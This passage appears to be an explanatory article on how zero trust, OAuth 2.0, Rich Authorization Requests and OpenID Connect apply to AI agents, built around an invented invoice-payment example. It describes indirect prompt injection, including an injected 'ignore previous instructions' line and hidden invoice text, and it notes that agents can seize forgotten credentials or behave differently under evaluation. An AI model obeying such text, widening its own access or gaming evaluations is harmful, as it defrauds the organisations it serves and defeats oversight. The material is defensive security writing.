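# Identity Standards for AI Agents: Zero Trust, OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE

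## The access problem an AI agent poses

Identity standards are published technical rules that a computer system uses to establish who or what is making a request and what that party may do. Engineers wrote most of today's standards for people logging in to websites, applications fetching data from other applications, and server software exchanging data with other server software. AI agents now depend on the same rules. An AI agent is software that repeatedly uses a large language model (the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT and Claude) and calls tools until a task ends. A tool is any outside function the software can trigger, such as a database search or a bank transfer.

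Four standards recur in discussions of AI agents: zero trust architecture, OAuth 2.0 with its extension Rich Authorization Requests, OpenID Connect, and SPIFFE. How far they can be applied to agents is still an open question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies and government agencies. They began by asking the public a long list of questions, including how to establish "least privilege" for an agent, meaning no more access than the job requires, when nobody can fully predict in advance which actions the job will require.

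### The agent loop

Suppose an employee tells a company's AI assistant to pay a 420-euro invoice from Marlow Paper. The assistant starts without the invoice, which is in a document store, and without Marlow's bank details, which are in the supplier record in a different database. It also can't move money itself, because only the payment service can do that.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, break an agent's work into six steps. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. With the invoice filled in, and with a note of who has to identify whom, the steps run like this:

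1. The employee sends the request. The assistant has to know which employee this is. The employee also needs some reason to believe that the window on the screen belongs to the company's assistant, and usually relies on the operating system or platform for that.
2. The assistant sends context to the model: the employee's words, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and, on later rounds, the results of earlier calls. Where the model runs as a separate service, that service has to identify the assistant before it answers.
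3. The model returns output that selects a tool and supplies the details of the call, for instance a search for the latest invoice from Marlow Paper. No new party appears here, so there is nobody to identify.
4. The assistant calls the tool. Whichever service receives the call has to identify the assistant and, because the assistant is acting for someone, the employee as well.
5. The service returns a result, which the assistant adds to the context. The assistant has to know that the answer came from the real supplier database and not from an impostor. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat until the task is done.
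6. The assistant reports back to the employee.

Steps 1 and 6 are optional, since a scheduled job or another agent can also set the loop going.

For the invoice, the loop runs at least three times, once each to fetch the document, look up the supplier and pay. The model has therefore processed the invoice's text before it makes the payment call, and the amount and account number in that call may come from the text. At step 5 the assistant can verify which server delivered the invoice, but this check doesn't establish who wrote it.

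The model only produces text. Ordinary program code around it turns that text into a request to the payment service and attaches the credentials. Kasselman and colleagues strictly require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials, because a manipulated input could otherwise lead it to use or disclose them. The payment service therefore receives a call from the assistant's program and cannot observe the model or what the model has just read.

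### Who is asking, and for whom

A principal is a person, an organization or a piece of software that a system can identify and give permissions to. The employee is a principal, and in a well-run company the assistant is one too. A workload is a running piece of software, such as a service, a scheduled job or an agent (under the definition Kasselman and colleagues adopt).

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that principal may do. In an office, for example, a badge proves that someone works in accounts, but a separate rule determines whether accounts staff may send 420 euros without a second signature.

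When an agent acts for a person, authentication happens twice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, separates the two tasks. One is to authenticate the agent software as a client the service trusts. The other is to authenticate the person and capture their intention to delegate particular permissions.

In OAuth, the client is the application that asks for access, which here is the assistant. The authorization server issues access tokens after applying the company's policy and, where needed, asking the user. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that records what access was granted. The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and it checks the token first. In the example, the payment service, the document store and the supplier database are all resource servers.

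*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists several things the payment service could be identifying when it identifies "the assistant". The name could refer to the trained model, which many companies may share, or to the configured agent, with its standing instructions and tools. It could also refer to the workload, meaning one process on one machine, and a single configuration may run as thousands of these at once. Or it could refer to the authority a person has delegated, which any of the others can carry. A credential for one of these proves little about the rest. If the company swapped in a different model, for example, the process might well present the same name to the payment service.

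The relation between the employee and the assistant can also take different forms. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines two, impersonation and delegation. A principal that impersonates another receives the other's rights within a defined context and becomes indistinguishable from it there. Under delegation, the principal keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it acts as a representative. If the assistant pays the invoice by impersonation, the log shows that the employee paid Marlow Paper, whereas under delegation it shows that the assistant paid for the employee. The authorization server can restrict impersonation to certain actions, a short period or a single use, but the record of who acted is still lost.

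That loss is common. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments about the concept paper, says the practice of giving agents one's own work and personal passwords has spread quickly. If the Marlow payment turns out to be wrong, an auditor cannot tell from such a login whether the employee or the software made the mistake.

### What the payment service has to know

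A payment service receives a request to transfer 420 euros to a certain account. Before moving the money, the service must determine four things.

- Which software is calling?
- For whom is it calling?
- What permission does it have?
- Is this payment the one the employee asked for?

South describes the central question for any service as whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this party, at this time. This covers the first three questions. The fourth is different because the payment can be wrong even when everything about the caller is in order. The document store might hold a forged Marlow invoice with a thief's account number on it, or the model might misread a smudged scan and the assistant might send 4,200 euros. In both cases the assistant is genuine, the employee did ask for a payment to Marlow, and the permission covers supplier payments. Otsuka and colleagues make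 the same point about workload identity in general, which they say "authenticates the container and not the content".

A narrower permission helps. If the token allows only one payment of 420 euros to the account in Marlow's supplier record, the payment service can refuse a payment of 4,200 euros or a payment to the thief's account. This moves part of the fourth question into the third, where software can check it. But the protection depends on where the permission's terms come from. If the assistant fills them in after the model has read the forged invoice, even a narrow token will authorize the wrong payment.

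### Why agents strain older assumptions

An ordinary online banking form leaves little doubt about what a person intends. The person types 420, picks Marlow from a list of payees and presses a button, which is evidence that they approved the payment. South contrasts such structured input, which gives a clear and auditable sign of intent, with what people give an agent, such as a scanned invoice and a voice command, or a long email thread with an instruction on top. The agent must infer from this material what the person wants and how much authority they meant to give it.

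An agent also chooses its calls while it is running, based on model output that does not exist until the task is under way. In a conventional application, a programmer decides in advance which calls the code can make, so an administrator can read the list and grant matching permissions. NIST warns that agents may try several paths to a goal and use tools or data nobody expected them to use, with results as bad as the deletion of entire datasets or codebases. It adds that tight permissions do not fully solve the problem, because an agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The administrator must choose between permissions broad enough for any path the agent might take and permissions so narrow that legitimate tasks fail halfway.

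An agent may also need access after the user has gone home. The employee might ask the assistant at five o'clock to pay Marlow once the warehouse confirms delivery, and the confirmation might arrive at midnight. This problem existed before agents, but agents make it routine. For cases where no user has an active session, Jones and colleagues already allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, a credential the client uses to obtain access after its original credential expires. South points out that long tasks can outlast their access tokens, and that these must be renewed without giving the agent more standing access than it needs.

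Access also gets more complicated as the number of services grows. One small invoice involves three, and each may rely on a different authorization server. A tool may itself be another agent that makes its own calls. Asking the employee to approve each step is an unreliable safeguard, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. NIST compares this to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send approval prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "yes" to make them stop.

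The hardest part of the access problem comes from what agents read. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces it to a habit of software developers. They combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. In the paper's example, a recruiting system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later read. White text on a white invoice, telling the agent to disregard the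 supplier record and pay into a new account, would work the same way.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which make the database engine treat the typed text as data whatever it contains. David C argues that no equivalent may ever exist for language models. A model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which text is instruction and which is data. Training and filtering can lower the odds of a successful attack (later experiments measure by how much), but the underlying mechanism still does not separate the two.

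An AI agent can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on behalf of a party who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the request came from the compiler, which had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

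The compiler had both its own permission and the user's, and it could not indicate which one it was using for which file. Hardy found no faulty line of code. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it.

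The assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The company has given it the right to pay suppliers. Whoever wrote the invoice has no such right, but can exploit the assistant's if a sentence in the invoice changes the model's output. Hardy's remedy only partly applies, because it depends on a programmer who knows whose authority applies to each write. The model receives the employee's request and the invoice's text as a single sequence of tokens. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage with ordinary, predictable code outside the model.

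David C recommends that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges, a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. This is excellent advice for an assistant that summarizes strangers' emails, but it is too restrictive for one that pays invoices. An assistant that has read Marlow's PDF would have Marlow's rights over the company's bank account, which are none, so the rule would block both the fraud and the legitimate payment. Something other than the model that read the invoice has to authorize the transfer.

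### What the four standards contribute

Specialists disagree about whether the existing standards are the right place to start. Otsuka and colleagues hold that designers must build agent identity from first principles because agents differ too much from the humans earlier systems were made for. South treats an agent calling outside services as essentially a client application, so years of experience with OAuth and OpenID Connect apply, but also expects trouble once agents work across organizations or pass tasks to one another. For the Marlow payment, South's starting point seems better on the first three questions, because a payment service has to ask them about any software that acts for a customer. The case for something new is much stronger on the fourth question.

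Under zero trust architecture, a system should check each request and not trust it because of the part of the network it came from. OAuth 2.0 lets the employee grant the assistant limited access without giving it a password. Rich Authorization Requests lets that grant specify an amount and a payee, whereas a plain OAuth grant might carry only a broad label such as "payments". OpenID Connect gives the assistant a signed statement of who logged in and how. SPIFFE gives the assistant's running process a name and a signed document that proves the name to other software.

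## Zero trust: checking every request (from 2010)

For decades, companies protected their systems mainly at the edge of the network. A firewall filtered traffic between the company's network and the internet to block outsiders, and anyone logged in on the inside could reach many systems. The payment service at such a company might accept the Marlow transfer simply because the request came from an address on the office network.

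In *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) describe two weaknesses in this arrangement. An intruder who got past the firewall could move from one machine to the next with little resistance, which security engineers call lateral movement. The network's edge also became hard to locate, because staff worked from home on their own laptops, with software that ran in other companies' data centers.

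In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a security group, publicized "de-perimeterization", a criticism of the practice of trusting everything inside a company's network. In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, used the term "zero trust" for the alternative and argued that companies should be as suspicious of traffic on their own network as of traffic from the internet. Google put a similar idea into practice after intruders broke into its corporate systems in 2009. Its program, BeyondCorp, placed internal applications behind a proxy that checked the user and the device, so an engineer got no more access in the office than in a café.

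Rose and colleagues compare the older model to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust shrinks the boarding area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects. For the Marlow payment, that means directly in front of the payment service.

### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define the approach through seven tenets, which they present as ideals that a company may not meet in full:

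1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. The company secures all communication, wherever it takes place. A call from inside the office has to meet the same requirements as a call from outside.
3. The company grants access to individual resources, one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs. Approval to read the document store gives no access to the payment service.
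4. Access depends on a policy that can take changing facts into account: who is asking, with what software, from what device, and possibly how they have behaved and whether an attack is under way.
5. The company monitors the integrity and security of all the devices and software it owns or works with, and trusts none of them by default.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access, every time, and the system may repeat them while a session continues.
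7. The company collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

### How one payment request gets a decision

Three components implement these tenets. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and logs the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path to the resource and issuing any credential the session needs. These two make up the policy decision point. The policy enforcement point sits on the path and allows, monitors and eventually ends each connection. The components exchange instructions on a separate channel that ordinary applications can't reach.

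Suppose the assistant has read the invoice and now asks to pay 420 euros. The enforcement point, a gateway in front of the payment service, holds the request and forwards it to the administrator, which passes it to the engine. The engine runs what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm, which takes five kinds of input. The third column gives invented details of each for the Marlow payment.

| Input | What it contains | For the Marlow payment |
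|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource wanted, and facts about the requester | A transfer, requested by an approved version of the assistant |
| Subject database | Known people and processes, with their attributes and privileges | The employee works in accounts; the assistant may submit supplier payments |
| Asset database | The known state of each machine, for comparison with its observed state | The assistant's server has the latest security fixes |
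| Resource requirements | Minimum conditions for using the resource | The employee logged in with a second factor; payments above 1,000 euros need another approver |
| Threat intelligence | Reports of current attacks and malicious software | No report concerns this server |

Once the engine approves the request, the administrator configures the gateway and issues a credential for the session. The gateway then lets the payment through, and the connection closes when the work is done.

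If the forged invoice, with the thief's account number on it, is in the document store, nothing in the third column changes and the engine again approves the payment. The engine handles the misread scan better, but only because someone at the company set a 1,000-euro threshold, which the 4,200-euro payment exceeds.

What the engine can detect depends on its algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm requires every condition to hold, whereas a score-based one adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. An algorithm can also judge each request on its own or in light of the requester's recent history. Rose and colleagues prefer using history where the infrastructure allows it. In their example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and the system sends an alert if the count passes 100. With history, the engine might stop payment of the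 forged invoice because the company has never paid that account. The same check would also stop the first payment to every new supplier, and Rose and colleagues expect a "tuning" period in which the system refuses legitimate requests until administrators adjust the rules.

### When services have identities too

The 2020 model covers software as well as people, but cloud computing gave it much more software to cover. A single cloud application may consist of many small services that call one another and run in several data centers, so a network address reveals little about which service is calling. For such applications, *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023; SP 800-207A) describes a shift from controls based on network addresses to controls based on identities, with policies that consider the calling service as well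 as the user.

Such policies need a platform to enforce them, and Chandramouli and Butcher name its parts. An API gateway checks calls as they enter an application. A sidecar proxy, a small program that runs beside a service and handles its traffic, checks calls between services inside the application. An identity system such as SPIFFE gives each service a name it can prove, so the same policy can then apply wherever the service runs.

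For the Marlow payment, the company could write a rule that the payment service accepts calls only from the assistant, and only when the assistant acts for someone in accounts. An agent fits into this scheme as one more named service, but imperfectly, because knowing the assistant's name does little to predict which calls the model will select.

### The tenets applied to an agent

Tenet 1, which treats everything as a resource, applies to agents with little change. The document store, the supplier database and the payment service are all resources, as are the model's service and any memory the assistant keeps between tasks. The assistant is also a resource, since other agents may call it.

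The rule against trusting a network location (tenet 2) applies directly to AI agents, so an assistant is not trusted just because it runs on a server in the company's own building. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, recommends mutual TLS for every call an agent makes to a service or another agent. Mutual TLS is an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity. It keeps an intruder on the network from altering the invoice on its way from the document store.

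Per-session access (tenet 3) also applies to agents. In the guidance's example, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts and then relies on stored approvals, so an attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a fresh check. But a session is an awkward unit for an agent, because Rose and colleagues accept a check made "sometime recently", and an assistant can read a hostile document between that check and the payment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, argue that access should be decided at each tool call. That seems right for agents, because the text that shapes the next call can change within a session.

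Least privilege, the other half of tenet 3, applies to an agent as much as to anyone. If the assistant doesn't have permission to change supplier records, instructions in an invoice can't make it change them. The hard part is still choosing the assistant's permissions in advance.

Dynamic policy (tenet 4) is the first tenet that transfers poorly to agents. The engine can observe the assistant's software version and the state of its server, but behavior is much harder to use. The employee in human resources has a regular pattern of work, but an agent may read ten records on Monday and three thousand on Tuesday because somebody gave it a different task. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may also act differently when given what appears to be the same prompt. A score-based engine needs a measure of how far to trust the agent at this moment, and the model doesn't supply one.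 Asking the model for a confidence rating would not help much, since text that can redirect a payment can also influence the rating. The guidance recommends "agent reputation and trust scoring" and lower trust after anomalies, but gives no method for calculating the score. It also warns that agents may change their behavior under evaluation, which makes a clean test record weak evidence.

Monitoring the state of devices and software (tenet 5) has a similar gap. Under the guidance, agents should prove cryptographically that they run the expected, unmodified code. This would catch an attacker who replaced the assistant's program. In the invoice attack, however, the program, model and server are exactly as the company installed them, and only the text in the model's context has changed.

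Repeated authentication (tenet 6) technically works for agents. Software can prove its identity automatically, so the guidance can require fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, which would be intolerable for a person. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. It does little about a misled model, because the assistant that has just read the forged invoice still holds its own key and passes the check. Later standards let one system signal to another that access should end mid-session, but a person or system must first detect that the agent has gone wrong.

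Collecting information (tenet 7) also applies to agents, but long chains of model output make the logs large and repetitive, and the directorate expects reviewers to have trouble finding what matters. If an agent is tricked into making a payment, the log also shows the payment as a permitted action under the agent's correct name.

Rose and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2020. They discussed AI software that helps run a company's security systems, called its authentication an open issue, and warned that an attacker might trick it into a task the attacker had no right to perform. They also conceded that someone with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. A misled assistant may do the same, even if no one has stolen its credentials.

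Surapani and colleagues suggest adding to NIST's five inputs a record of where the content behind a proposed action came from. The engine could then check whether that content is allowed to trigger the action. For example, a rule could require account numbers to come from the supplier record and never from an invoice, which would stop the theft as long as the record is correct. Knowing the content's origin would not alone distinguish the forged invoice from the real one, since both appear to come from an outside supplier.

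### What official guidance asks for

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and its German counterpart, the BSI, wrote the first of two government documents on the subject. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) is the French agency's page for a joint paper that had already appeared in 2025. The paper recommends limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. According to a summary by Uniandes, a Colombian university, its six principles cover:

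- authentication and authorization
- restrictions on input and output
- sandboxing, which means running software in a sealed-off environment
- monitoring, reporting and control
- threat intelligence
- awareness

Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reports that the two agencies warn against blindly trusting the output or automated actions of a system that an attacker may have compromised. This warning extends zero trust from the caller's identity to the model's output, an extension that AI agents need. The agencies also accept that "residual risks may remain" even if a developer follows every principle.

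The six-agency guidance is more specific about access. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six, announced it on May 1, 2026. The guidance tells developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, keep a registry of approved agents, and refuse access to any agent or key not in the registry. Operators should send each request to a central policy decision point and issue credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. Agents must not change their own privileges. A person must approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

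One of its scenarios resembles the Marlow case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Checking every request would not have been enough to stop the payments, because the agent's permissions covered each of them. Narrower permissions and a human approver would have given more protection.

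The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would exclude a tool that moves money out of a company's bank account.

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues at NIST planned to apply SP 800-207 in their project on agent identity, but they were still asking the public how zero trust principles could apply to an agent's authorization. Companies have also published frameworks. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), for example, calls for permissions scoped to each task. Anthropic also concedes that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

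### An architecture, not a message format

SP 800-207 does not specify what the assistant should send to the payment service. The policy administrator may issue a credential for the session, but the document does not define the credential's fields, its signature or a way to express "420 euros to Marlow Paper". As a result, two companies that follow all seven tenets may be unable to read each other's credentials.

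When Rose and colleagues surveyed vendors, they found no single product that provided zero trust, and many products that connected only through interfaces one company controlled. Makers of login tools often had to write a separate adapter for each cloud provider or identity system. Rose and colleagues concluded that no single protocol could move a company to zero trust, and in 2020 they judged the market too immature for widespread adoption. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build example systems for its practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*.

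A company that wants to check every request therefore has to take its credentials and message formats from other standards. In the Marlow example, zero trust puts a checkpoint in front of the payment service, and OAuth 2.0 supplies the token that the checkpoint inspects. The two do different jobs there, though the six-agency guidance lists them side by side as frameworks a company might use, almost as if they were alternatives.

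## OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and Rich Authorization Requests (2012 to 2023)

Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data on another website asked for that person's password. A photo-printing service, for example, logged in to a photo-sharing site as the customer and fetched the pictures. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The printing service had to store the password, typically in readable form, so a break-in there exposed everything the password protected. The service also got access to the whole account when it needed only the photos. To revoke one application's access, the customer had to change the password, which shut out all the others too.

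An assistant that logs in to the payment service with the employee's own password brings all of these problems back.

OAuth 2.0 gives the application its own credential, an access token with separate limits and an expiry date. Hardt defines four roles: the client, the authorization server, the resource server and the resource owner, who can grant access to the resource. In the Marlow example, the resource owner is the employee, whom the company allows to approve supplier payments.

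### The authorization code flow

Most people have used this flow by clicking a button such as "connect your account". The developers first register the assistant with the authorization server, though some servers also let software register itself. They receive a public client identifier and usually a client secret. They also register a redirect URI, the web address where the server will send the employee's browser back.

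*Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) defines PKCE (pronounced "pixy"), an extension to OAuth 2.0.

1. The assistant's program generates a random string of at least 43 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it. It then runs the string through SHA-256, a hash function whose output nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. The output is the code challenge.
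2. The assistant sends the employee's browser to the authorization server with the client identifier, the redirect URI, the access it wants, the code challenge and a random value called `state`.
3. The authorization server authenticates the employee and displays the request, and the employee approves it.
4. The server sends the browser back to the redirect URI with an authorization code and the same `state` value. The assistant checks that `state` matches, so an attacker can't slip in a response from some other login.
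5. The assistant contacts the authorization server directly and presents the code, the code verifier and its client secret. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 2. It also checks that the code belongs to this client and this redirect URI, and that nobody has used it before.
6. The server returns an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
7. The assistant attaches the access token to its request to the payment service, which checks that the token is valid, has not expired and covers the request.

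Each party handles only part of this information:

| Party | Handles | Never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's browser | The password as the employee types it, the code challenge, `state`, the authorization code | The code verifier, the client secret, any token |
| Assistant | The code, the verifier, the client secret, the tokens | The employee's password |
| Authorization server | The login, the request for access, the employee's decision, the code and verifier | The payment request |
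| Payment service | The access token, the payment request | The password, the code, the verifier, the refresh token |

Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of the browser, where it could end up in the history or a log. The code does pass through the browser, but it works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.

PKCE stops someone who steals the code from exchanging it for a token. On a phone, an application can ask the operating system to hand it every redirect that starts with a certain prefix, and a malicious application can register the same prefix. It then receives the code at step 4 and exchanges it for a token. A client secret doesn't help, because every copy of a phone application contains the same secret and anyone can extract it. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal note that attackers had already used this method. With PKCE, the malicious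 application doesn't have the verifier, so the exchange at step 5 fails.

The original standard also included two shortcuts. One returned the access token straight through the browser, and the other let the user type a password into the client, which exchanged it for a token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) advises against the first and forbids the second, partly because it trains people to enter their password in the wrong places. It also requires every authorization server to support PKCE and every client that cannot keep a secret to use it, and recommends PKCE for all other clients.

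The approval at step 3 is not always reliable evidence of the employee's intent. Hardt allows the server to establish approval by "other means" than asking, such as a company policy that approves the assistant for everyone in accounts. An employee who does click "approve" may do so only once, when they connect the assistant to the payment service. A refresh token then lets the assistant keep obtaining access, and the Marlow invoice might arrive months after that approval.

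### When software acts for itself

The client credentials flow involves no browser or user. The assistant authenticates to the authorization server as itself and receives a token. Hardt intends the flow for resources the client controls, or for access it has arranged with the server in advance. According to *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016), Facebook, for example, let companies' applications use it to fetch reports on the companies' own advertisements.

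This flow suits a nightly job that counts unpaid invoices, but not the Marlow payment. The token would identify only the assistant and would carry the same permission whoever had typed the request. The payment service could not distinguish an accountant from a marketing intern, so the assistant would have to check the requester's authority itself. Hardy's compiler was in much the same position. The flow is still tempting to use for agents because it works without a user present.

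Both flows depend on the client proving its identity. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend using a key pair for this rather than a shared secret, because the authorization server then stores no secret that an intruder could steal.

### OpenID Connect: who logged in

Websites soon used OAuth to log people in, although it was not designed for that. Fett and colleagues describe how someone could log in to Pinterest with a Facebook account. Pinterest obtained an access token, used it to get the user's identifier from Facebook, and logged the user in.

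A dishonest site can exploit this to impersonate its users. Suppose the employee also uses Facebook to log in to a dishonest quiz site, which then holds a genuine token for the employee. The quiz site presents the token to a second website, which checks with Facebook whose token it is and logs the quiz site's owner in as the employee. The second website can prevent this by checking which client Facebook issued the token to, but its developers can easily miss this check because plain OAuth does not include it.

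OpenID Connect appeared in 2014 and standardized the login. Its current text, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), describes it as a "simple identity layer" over OAuth 2.0. The client adds `openid` to the scope it requests at step 2 and receives an ID token along with the access token at step 6. The ID token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of named values, called claims, signed by the authorization server.

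| Claim | Meaning | In the Marlow example |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token | The company's login server |
| `sub` | A stable identifier for the user | The employee's account number |
| `aud` | The intended recipient | The assistant's client identifier |
| `iat`, `exp` | Time of issue and expiry | 9:00:00 and 9:05:00 |
| `nonce` | A random value from the client's own request | Ties the token to this login |
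| `auth_time` | When the user last logged in | 8:58 |
| `acr` | The kind or strength of the login | Password plus a second factor |

The `aud` claim prevents the quiz site's trick. An ID token issued for the quiz site has that site's identifier in this field, so any other website must reject it.

The audience claim is also the main reason not to use an ID token as an access token. *OpenID Connect 1.0 Nuances*, from the documentation for the open-source login server Authelia, compares the two kinds of token from one login. The ID token's audience is the client, which should read the token and not forward it. That token is also valid for only 215 seconds. An access token is meant for a service. If the payment service accepted ID tokens, any application the employee had logged in to with the company account, such as one for ordering lunch, could forward its own copy and request a transfer. An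 ID token also has no field for what its holder may do. It would show the payment service that someone in accounts logged in at 8:58, but not that they had asked anyone to pay Marlow Paper.

OpenID Connect has since gained recognition outside the web industry. In May 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, adopted it as a recommendation, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

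### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever sends them. The client copies the token into a header of its request. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares such a token to cash, which a thief can spend as easily as the owner. An assistant that calls many services presents tokens in many places, and a token can leak at any of them.

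Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues advise authorization servers to issue each token for a single resource server if possible, and they require every resource server to refuse tokens meant for another. An intruder in the document store could not then use the assistant's document token to make payments.

The other precaution is to bind the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief would need both. OAuth has two standard ways of doing this.

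With mutual TLS binding, a standard from 2020, the assistant presents a certificate when it connects to the authorization server, which records a hash of the certificate with the token. The assistant then presents the same certificate to the payment service, which checks it against the hash. A thief who copies the token can't use it there without the certificate's private key.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a 2023 standard, works inside the request and needs no certificate. The assistant generates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the assistant sends a small signed statement that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The payment service checks the signature against the key in the token and checks that the statement matches the request. Someone who steals the token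 and one old statement can't use them at a different address, or for long at the same one.

Mutual TLS suits servers whose operators already manage certificates. It is awkward in a browser, and behind a proxy that ends the encrypted connection and must then pass the certificate details to the service. DPoP avoids both problems, but its signed statement doesn't cover the request body, which contains the amount and account number. Encryption protects these in transit but leaves the payment service with no signed record of them. Flanagan reports that in September 2026 the OAuth working group discussed a third method based on HTTP Message Signatures, a general way of signing parts of a web request, including a digest of the body. The method is still a proposal.

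Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend key-bound access tokens but do not require them. Binding also protects only against token theft, so it does not help when a model has been misled.

### Why a scope is coarse

At step 2 the client requests access, normally with a scope, which is a list of short, space-separated text labels such as `invoices.read payments`. The authorization server defines the labels, and each one adds a range of access. The server may grant less than the client requested, but it must tell the client what the difference is.

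Labels work well when the choices are few and known in advance. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, May 2023), the standard also known as RFC 9396 or RAR, gives an example of a request that labels can't express: transferring 45 euros to one particular merchant. A company could invent a label such as `pay-420-eur-marlow`, but the authorization server would have to parse it, and every service would end up with its own syntax packed into a string without spaces. Labels can also be ambiguous. If one authorization server covers both an email service and a file store, a token with the scope `read` might give access to both.

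RAR adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which can appear wherever a scope can. It holds a list of objects in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Only one field is compulsory in every object, `type`, which names the kind of access and determines which other fields the object may have. The standard offers five common fields that designers of a type may use or ignore:

- `locations`: the addresses of the services where the access applies
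- `actions`: what the client may do there, such as `read`
- `datatypes`: the kinds of data involved
- `identifier`: one specific resource, such as an account
- `privileges`: levels of privilege, such as `admin`

An object requests every combination of the values it lists. If the assistant lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `invoices` and `supplier_records` in a single object, it is asking for all four combinations, including permission to change a supplier's bank details. To read both but write only to invoices, it has to send two objects.

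### The Marlow payment as a scope and as authorization_details

With a scope, the assistant's request for access to the payment service might contain only this:

```text
scope=payments
```

With RAR, the same request could look as follows. The fields come from the standard's own payment example, and the details are invented.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "locations": ["https://payments.example.com"],
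    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": {
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount": "420.00"
    },
    "creditorName": "Marlow Paper",
    "creditorAccount": {
      "iban": "DE02120300000000202051"
    },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1187"
  }
]
```

Suppose the label `payments` covers all supplier payments and the payment service applies no other rule, such as the 1,000-euro threshold. The two tokens would then have these effects:

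| What the assistant tries to do | Token with the scope | Token with the details |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 420 euros to the account above | Allowed | Allowed |
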